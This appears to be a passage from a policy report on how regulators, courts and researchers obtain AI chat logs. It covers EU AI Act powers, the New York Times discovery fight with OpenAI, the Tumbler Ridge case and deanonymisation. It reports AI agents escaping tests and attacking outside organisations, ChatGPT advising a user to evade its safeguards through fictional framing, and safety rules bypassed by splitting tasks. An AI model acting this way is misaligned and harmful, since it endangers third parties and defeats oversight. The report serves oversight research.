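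Requests for usage logs are harder to justify because Article 78 allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data. A request for a million people's conversations would probably fail that requirement. The Commission would have a better case for requesting a few thousand anonymized conversations that a company's classifiers had flagged for hacking, to check whether the company acts on its own alerts.

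The AI Act does not let the Commission search a developer's offices or compel its staff to testify, so the Commission depends on the company to find the right records. The first sets of transcripts OpenAI gave METR left out most of the attack. The Commission could fine a company for a negligently incomplete answer like that, but only if it noticed that records were missing.

### Testing the model

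Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate large-scale risks from one of the most capable models. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through the company's API or other technical means.

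More detailed rules took effect on 10 August. Access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and anything the company's own employees can use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators did, which would stop the company from learning which tests they ran.

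Article 92 gives access to a model but not to its past conversations. Evaluators would produce new logs when they tested the model, and with employee-level access they should be able to read its chain of thought. They might also be able to repeat a failure. METR could not query the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but the Commission could order OpenAI to make it available if the Act covers that prototype.

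Binding powers should at least get regulators access sooner. Without them, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The AI Office may still struggle to analyse the data it obtains. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Pisonero Hernández reported on it for Agence Europe, and METR found that analysing even a single incident can take a great deal of computing.

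### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

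The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
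| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. It must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. This is far more than California requires, but the Code does not require a company to attach its transcripts. Without transcripts, officials might have accepted OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, which differed from what METR found in the logs. Companies must keep their documentation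 of an incident for five years, but that documentation may not include every transcript.

Whether the Hugging Face break-in met the legal definition is debatable. Nobody was hurt, but the theft of private code might count as serious harm to property. The Code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters considered a serious cyberattack reportable, though a voluntary code cannot widen the law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. Under the five-day rule, OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July.

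According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a company's report as an admission of wrongdoing. Someone suing the company in California could still try to use the report.

### Logs of high-risk systems

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. These systems are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Regulators can obtain the provider's logs if they give reasons for their request.

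These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which was written before the amendment, gives the original date of August 2026.

Logs kept under the rules may also lack detail. Article 12 requires them to record only events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. If an agent rejected a job applicant in January 2028, the employer might log only the time, the model version and the decision, and argue that this is enough. A regulator investigating discrimination would also want the reasoning. If the applicant did not complain until September, the employer might already have deleted the logs.

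Zhang identifies another gap. Article 12 is written as if a provider controls a central log, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer may have no such provider. Zhang proposes software that keeps a tamper-evident record on the user's machine.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test involves two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026: the Hugging Face break-in, and attacks on three outside organisations by an Anthropic model that reached the internet during testing. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo of Reuters reported that officials said on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, that it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

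The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports more than 30 recipients.

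Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the inquiries into the two companies in October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission has not published the requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for transcripts.

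Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" from OpenAI and Anthropic. The August rules let the Commission demand logs before it opens a formal investigation. A formal investigation can lead to a fine, but the Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

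Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine anyone for breaking it only three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after it gained that power, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

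Both companies' models were taking tests when they attacked outsiders, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to such tests at all. Their argument has two main parts:

1. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market.
2. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's article points out that "provider" and "placing on the market" have similarly narrow definitions, so a model that a company never offers to anyone may fall outside Article 55 entirely.

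This argument is strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which the company did not intend to release. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope, and the agents were running commands on real servers. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data about how a system performs in its intended use, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

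The Commission's best reply is that developers of models that are, or will be, on sale must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that this duty applies before release too. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, is available to the public, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that its whole test falls outside the law.

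The Commission may be able to include the prototype too. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main training run, and the developer's later modifications are part of the same model. If OpenAI built the prototype on the same base as a model it sells, the Commission could treat the two as one model. Outsiders cannot tell whether they share a base because OpenAI removed the details of the prototype's training from METR's report, but the Commission could demand those details under Article 91.

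The Act may also cover models that a company uses internally but never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt. Pistillo, who works at the safety lab Apollo Research, similarly thinks the Act arguably applies once a company puts a model to work internally, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. On his reading, the Act does not apply to earlier testing. The prototype would then be covered if OpenAI's staff already relied on it for everyday work, and probably not if they were only testing it.

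The Commission has a good case for demanding logs from tests of released models, but a doubtful one for models that are never released. This distinction is awkward because developers often test their most dangerous models before deciding whether to release them. An amendment could extend the incident duty to any model that gets into somebody else's systems, whatever the developer was using it for.

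### What researchers and the public get

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to logs. The closest power belongs to its scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the Commission. A third of the panel's members can authorise a request for the Commission to seek information from a company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they could not simply publish what they read.

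The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This sensible precaution could count against METR, which has recently worked under agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic and has more experience of reading such logs than almost anyone. The AI Office has separately asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", which usually means outsiders testing a model from inside the company (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

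Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chain of thought and, with some exceptions, versions with the fewest safeguards. Researchers can use this access to produce their own transcripts, but not to see how customers use the models.

Under the DSA, by contrast, a vetted researcher chooses her own question and can obtain data about real users, though only from designated services and only to study the risks the law lists. The AI Act covers models that businesses use through an API, and perhaps some internal agents, but the Commission chooses the questions. A researcher who suspects that a company's agents are deceiving its customers can send her evidence to the AI Office, which may or may not investigate. An employee who has seen the transcripts can use the AI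 Office's whistleblower tool, which may be safer than talking to an outside group.

Under the August rules, the Commission may not publish trade secrets or other confidential information that it obtains in formal proceedings. Only the accused company can ask to see the file, and only after it receives the preliminary findings, so Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, could not request access.

The Commission can make a company justify each confidentiality claim and describe what it has removed. It can also publish confidential material if the public interest outweighs the company's, after giving at least a week's notice. OpenAI made the final decision on which of its agents' messages METR could publish, but in a case under the AI Act the Commission would decide, subject to the courts. The Commission may no longer have the full transcripts when researchers later want to study them, because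 Article 78 requires it to delete data it no longer needs.

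## How courts and police obtain chat logs

American judges can order a company to hand over its chat logs, and police can get a warrant for them. Outsiders have obtained more chatbot conversations through one copyright case in New York than from all the donated and public collections described earlier combined. Lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada are about to make one user's conversations public.

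### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to build their models. Other publishers have since joined the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeats their articles word for word.

The first dispute was over deletion. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence, suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might delete their chats to avoid liability. A draft order on sampling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025), recorded her concern that the surviving chats might then differ from the deleted ones. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to "preserve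 and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

District Judge Sidney Stein, who hears objections to Wang's rulings, upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Researchers who study misuse have the same worry about deleted chats, but no law on researchers' access lets them stop the deletion. Wang had the power to stop it, and she used that power based on a plausible guess about how users behave. Her order affected hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. One of them, Aidan Hunt, asked to join the case so he could object, and she refused. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025.

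### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The publishers suing OpenAI later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI objected that each additional record would take more computing and engineering time, and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

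OpenAI then changed its position and offered to search the 20 million conversations itself, handing over only those involving the publishers, but Wang rejected the offer, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample with users' identifying details removed.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang reasoned that conversations with no trace of a news article could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and that defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Researchers also need conversations that don't match what they are studying, because they cannot calculate how common something is from the matches alone.

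Wang thought three safeguards dealt sufficiently with privacy:

- The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held.
- OpenAI would de-identify it.
- A protective order already governed how the two sides could use each other's evidence.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that she had given too little weight to the privacy of users who were not parties to the case. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people recorded by government wiretaps in a case OpenAI had cited, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. On proportionality, he wrote that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to order "the least burdensome discovery possible".

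Stein was right that a wiretap is more intrusive, since nobody had secretly intercepted these chats. But a person who tells ChatGPT about her divorce has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read about it. OpenAI argued for users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from an opponent. The technology blog Techdirt attacked the order in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, mainly on the grounds that anonymising chats may not keep them private.

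Courts will probably issue more orders like this one. OpenAI notes that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

### What the publishers received

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers said this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, making it harder to search for their articles.

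The sample also left out temporary, deleted and business chats, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the chosen conversations before handing over the sample and replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that the final sample contained too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, where it was most likely to draw on their articles.

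The publishers made these allegations in a July 2026 motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI. Their most serious charge concerns an OpenAI engineer's statement to the court in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had already built a de-identified set of 78 million conversations and tools to test it for copied text.

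In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce those 78 million conversations and another 10 million, under privacy rules that the two sides would work out. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes the order. The additional 10 million date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they could show what ChatGPT did without it. Both sets and the original 20 million make up the 108 million that Christakis mentions.

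*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the additional logs as "recently discovered". In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the larger set had been among the files they could inspect since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense because OpenAI had spent months fighting its release. Even with a judge's help, the publishers had trouble learning what OpenAI held, much as METR did with its first sets of transcripts.

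The conditions for reading the material were strict. The publishers' lawyers and experts examined training data, and some logs, in what they call a "sandbox". For the training data, this was a room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI provided. They complain that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and interrupted their searches. They accuse its engineers of erasing their search results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, and that no actual data was lost. For the 20 million conversations, OpenAI used controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

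### What the sample showed

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, reports that the company's expert found that 24 of the 20 million conversations repeated the publishers' work word for word, a rate of 0.00012%. The expert for the Times and the Daily News group found a rate of 0.00011%. Experts for the other publishers reported lower rates, down to 0.000002%. The lowest rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so the experts cannot all have been counting the same thing.

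The counts by OpenAI's expert and the Times's expert agree closely, which makes them more credible than a figure from either side alone, because each expert had a reason to find fault with the other's count. No study that an AI company has published from its own logs has been checked this way. But both experts used the same sample, so their agreement does not rule out the complaint that OpenAI had skewed it.

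The publishers' experts also sent OpenAI's models more than 250 million prompts to extract articles. According to OpenAI, the experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they tried to extract.

The judge had not decided the main copyright question as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Warrants, subpoenas and the Stored Communications Act

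Police and litigants can get a person's chats from the company or from the person. The usual American rules are these:

| Who wants the chats | From the company | From the user |
|---|---|---|
| Police | A warrant for the text; a subpoena or court order for some account details | A warrant to search a phone or computer |
| Police, in an emergency | The company may volunteer them | Sometimes a search without a warrant |
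| Someone suing the user | Unclear, if the Stored Communications Act applies | A discovery request |
| Someone suing the AI company | A discovery request, enforced by the judge | A subpoena |

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, forbids services such as email providers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Its exceptions include warrants, emergencies, and the consent of the sender or recipient, but not civil subpoenas. If the Act covers chatbots, a woman divorcing her husband would generally have to ask him for his chats, because OpenAI could not give them to her without his consent.

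It is unclear whether the Act covers them. Congress had in mind companies that carry messages between people or store files for customers. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI could count as the recipient, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

Chatbot conversations lack the special protection that covers conversations with a therapist or lawyer. Christakis describes them as ordinary records in law. American courts have disagreed on the narrower question of whether someone who uses a chatbot to prepare a court case can keep that preparation from the other side. In *Heppner*, a New York judge ordered disclosure of a defendant's exchanges with Claude, while in *Warner*, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT use of a woman representing herself.

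Lawyers already look for chats in ordinary disputes. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued social media companies over addiction, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. He had asked ChatGPT to explain something his father said about a possible million-dollar settlement.

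Governments have so far requested data on few OpenAI users. The company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. TechSpot reports that this was over four times the figure for the same period a year earlier. These figures understate how often police read chats, because officers often find them on a suspect's own device. OpenAI has not said how often it contacts the police on its own initiative.

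### Requests for everyone who typed a prompt

Police use an ordinary warrant to request the records of a named suspect. With a reverse-prompt warrant, they give an AI company a prompt and ask who typed it. Police have used the same method with Google searches. After an arson attack in Denver killed five people in 2020, detectives asked Google who had searched for the address of the house. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court let prosecutors use the results.

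American investigators sent OpenAI a similar request in 2025, which Forbes described as the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT users' data. They were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about harmless prompts he had used. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek. Few other people had probably typed that prompt, so the request carried little risk of exposing anyone else.

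A reverse-prompt warrant for everyone who asked how to poison someone without leaving a trace would also cover crime novelists and worried parents. Christakis sees *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court case about warrants for the location data of every phone near a crime scene, as a sign that reverse-prompt warrants may soon become common.

To answer a warrant for the names of everyone who typed a certain prompt, a company would run the same kind of search that a misuse researcher would want. The researcher needs to know how many people typed the prompt and how the model responded, but not who they were. An access law could therefore allow the search for research but forbid anyone to use the results to identify a user.

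Some services may soon be unable to answer either request. In May 2026, Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode for its chatbot that processes conversations inside hardware Meta cannot see into. Christakis points out that a company that cannot read a conversation cannot easily disclose it, but also cannot step in to prevent harm.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

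OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the shooting that automated checks had flagged her descriptions of gun violence in June 2025, and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided her messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others, which was its test for contacting the police. After the ban, she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

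The law allowed OpenAI to report her but did not require it to. Under the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, a company may give police the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI had even more freedom to disclose the messages.

OpenAI has used that discretion in other cases. Darren Zhou, a ChatGPT user in Florida, repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend, and OpenAI contacted the FBI. The FBI passed the information to local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to stalking and making threats, and received eight years' probation. Zhou had a particular target, which may have made the danger easier to judge.

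In the spring, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI also told the Canadian government that it would now report such an account under its revised rules.

### The ruling on the shooter's chats

Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. The shooter's chats became part of the court file, and OpenAI and Altman asked to keep them sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December.

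American courts presume that the public may see what the parties file, so OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley rejected each of the reasons it gave:

| OpenAI's reason | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The Canadian police are still investigating | The police had not asked for the chats to be sealed |
| British Columbia's privacy law | OpenAI's reference to it was "vague", and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month |
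| The Stored Communications Act | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

She also found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction.

Corley ordered the release for 8 December, but allowed tactical advice and instructions for making explosives or other weapons to be withheld for now. The two sides have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for keeping those passages sealed. The plaintiffs also wanted to remove sexual content that might involve a minor, but Corley refused because the case is partly about how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

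Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to make its argument about the Stored Communications Act, and other judges do not have to follow her. But if courts conclude that the Act does not cover chatbots, its ban on disclosure would not protect chats. Companies could then voluntarily give chats to the police without an emergency, subject to their own privacy promises and other laws. Police might also argue that they need only a subpoena, which is much easier to get than a warrant. Users would have to rely on the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, which American courts have often applied less strongly to records that people have given to a business.

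### A duty to alert the police

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national rule on when AI companies must report threats. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires services that store information for their users to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether this covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI stores its users' chats but the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

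A legal duty to report would have removed OpenAI's discretion in June 2025, but legislators would still have to decide how alarming a chat must be before a company has to report it. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot each week and one in 100,000 writes something that would worry a reviewer. Reporting them all would produce 10,000 reports a week, nearly all about people who would never hurt anyone. Some would be in a mental health crisis, and a visit from armed police could make things worse. (Christakis's examples of companies' referrals include an armed police call-out in Strasbourg.) Other users might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, though it isn't clear whether that would make them more or less dangerous.

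Legislators lack the evidence to choose a threshold. The Tumbler Ridge chats show what one killer wrote, but not how many other people wrote similar things and did not act on them. To find out, researchers would need a sample of accounts that OpenAI had flagged or banned for violent content, matched with what the users later did. The matching would be very intrusive, so a public body would probably have to do it and give researchers only the totals.

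### Lawsuits as a source of research data

Courts have several powers that vetted researchers lack. Judge Wang stopped OpenAI from deleting logs, chose a random sample over the company's own selection, and ordered it to produce more data when more turned out to exist. She also made an OpenAI witness testify again because he had come unprepared the first time. No company has given METR comparable powers, and a European regulator that approves a researcher's request does not supervise the work this closely.

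The publishers suing OpenAI could ask only for evidence relevant to their dispute. Their 20 million conversations probably include hundreds in which ChatGPT encouraged a delusion or helped a fraudster, but nobody in the case has a reason to count them. A public health researcher cannot study the sample because the protective order limits its use. The conversations also end in November 2024, so they don't cover OpenAI's later models.

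The information the parties obtain often stays secret too. A judge may allow redactions even in evidence they file with the court. The public copy of the publishers' July motion omits the share of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI has deleted and much of the testimony about its ability to search them. Anyone assessing how complete the sample is would need both.

The Tumbler Ridge chats will be much easier to study. They should show how ChatGPT treated one troubled person, including after she got around a ban. A random sample of conversations could not show this. The logs donated to Moore and colleagues have a similar advantage, but the users, or in one case a family, chose to share them. The shooter can't consent, and the people in the New York sample don't know whether they are in it.

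Before releasing a large sample, a judge could appoint a lawyer to argue for the users, so that their interests would at least be represented separately from the company's. The court could also ask a neutral expert to analyse the data and publish totals. Neither step would make the New York sample a lasting resource for research, because protective orders commonly require the parties to return or destroy confidential material when a case ends.

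## Protecting users and secrets when outsiders read logs

Nearly every way of getting access to usage logs involves de-identification, which Judge Wang counted among her safeguards for the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. De-identification is easy to defeat when the records are conversations.

### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for academics to study. It had replaced each username with a number, but all of one person's searches had the same number. Within days, New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people named Arnold. This also linked her name to her searches about numb fingers and single men in their sixties. AOL withdrew the data, but others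 had already copied it.

Tracing someone this way used to take a skilled person's time. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent with web search instead. They picked 40 AOL histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and left out users who had searched for their own names. The agent named 10 people (25%) whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, this rate is weak evidence of how many AOL customers in general could be identified.

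Several teams have tested the same method on interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, first used a model to find the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications that matched each project and found the right ones for six interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee at once. Li got round the models' safety rules by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless.

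Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answer is reasonable for volunteers, but it would not work for ChatGPT users whose chats a court or regulator had released without asking them.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports identifying 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection. It also reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent then identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users were not trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller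 share of people who are.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews using public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. The five best model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. Three models could name 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web. In the 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate from real interviews is a better guide to the risk for people who are not public figures, although Wen and Li used a small model for much of this search and a stronger one might have found more matches.

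Even a low re-identification rate matters in a large release. An attacker who could trace one in every thousand conversations to a user could trace 20,000 in a sample of 20 million.

Chatbot logs have been harder to trace than interviews so far. Ko and colleagues' agent identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and that person belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested a different attack, in which someone who already has a person's earlier chats tries to recognise that person's later, anonymous ones. They set the attack to wrongly match no more than 10% of strangers. It recognised 50% to 75% of users of AI coding agents, in a test with only about 30 known users, but at most about 10% of people in WildChat, where true matches were no more common than false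 ones. Tools that rewrote the text to disguise its author made almost no difference in either group.

### Removing identifiers automatically

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million chat messages. Logs that large can't be edited by hand, so companies use software. OpenAI has published its own tool, Privacy Filter, a small model for detecting eight kinds of detail, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. The results below come from the model's documentation (OpenAI, 2026) and from *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), the first large outside test.

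| Text | Share of personal details caught | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents in six languages | 98% | OpenAI |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 79.5% | OpenAI |
| Details with no words around them to explain what they are | 58% | OpenAI |
| Artificial financial documents in English | 49% | Uppala |

The last figure is partly due to stricter scoring, because Uppala counted a detail as caught only if the filter marked exactly where it began and ended. Uppala also found that the filter missed nearly all personal names in Ukrainian and Farsi texts. Those texts came from a general collection in which many names probably belonged to public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. In OpenAI's own tests in Russian and Arabic, the filter caught 86% to 89% of details.

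If someone's chat history contains 40 identifying details and a filter catches each with 98% probability, it has only about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of catching them all. Older tools catch fewer details. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Microsoft's widely used Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive items, while two general-purpose language models caught 74% and 77%.

Further training can reduce these misses. OpenAI raised the filter's score on the medical and legal questions from 79.5% to 96% by training it further on a tenth of the available examples. But even a perfect filter would still leave the clues that Li's agent used, because they were descriptions of research projects, not names or numbers. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter masks the people, date and phone number in a work email but leaves in a product launch and its "Q2 rollout", which a colleague might recognise.

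Wen and Li measured how much such clues matter. They took 143 artificial interviews that at least one of 12 model configurations had already solved, and tried several defences:

| Defence | Average share of interviews solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Removing the passages that a specially trained model considered risky | 35.1% |
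| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, the most successful model still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked better but would spoil the data for many studies, since a researcher could not tell whether a user really was a 16-year-old in Leeds. Some models also detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The specially trained model is more promising because it learned from the steps attackers had taken. However, it removed six times as much text as masking, and the people in a third of the interviews could still be identified.

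Removing identifiers is still worthwhile because it stops a reader from recognising a neighbour by accident and makes a leak less harmful. However, as *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues, anyone who holds conversation logs also has to limit who can see them and how much each reader gets.

### Minimum group sizes

A company can publish totals instead of conversations and leave out small groups, as Anthropic does with Clio. If a topic appears only when at least 50 people have discussed it, a reader should not be able to learn what any one of them wrote.

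A minimum group size can fail to protect users in two ways. Suppose a company publishes totals only for groups of at least 50 users. It reports that 51 users at a particular hospital discussed depression in May, and after a nurse leaves, it reports 50 for the same month with her account removed. Both totals meet the minimum, but the difference between them reveals that the nurse discussed depression. Someone can also create 49 fake accounts that discuss a rare disease, so that a single real patient brings the group up to 50. A minimum works best when the company publishes few overlapping totals and counts only established accounts.

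A minimum would also hide small groups of abusers, such as the resellers Anthropic found.

### Secure environments

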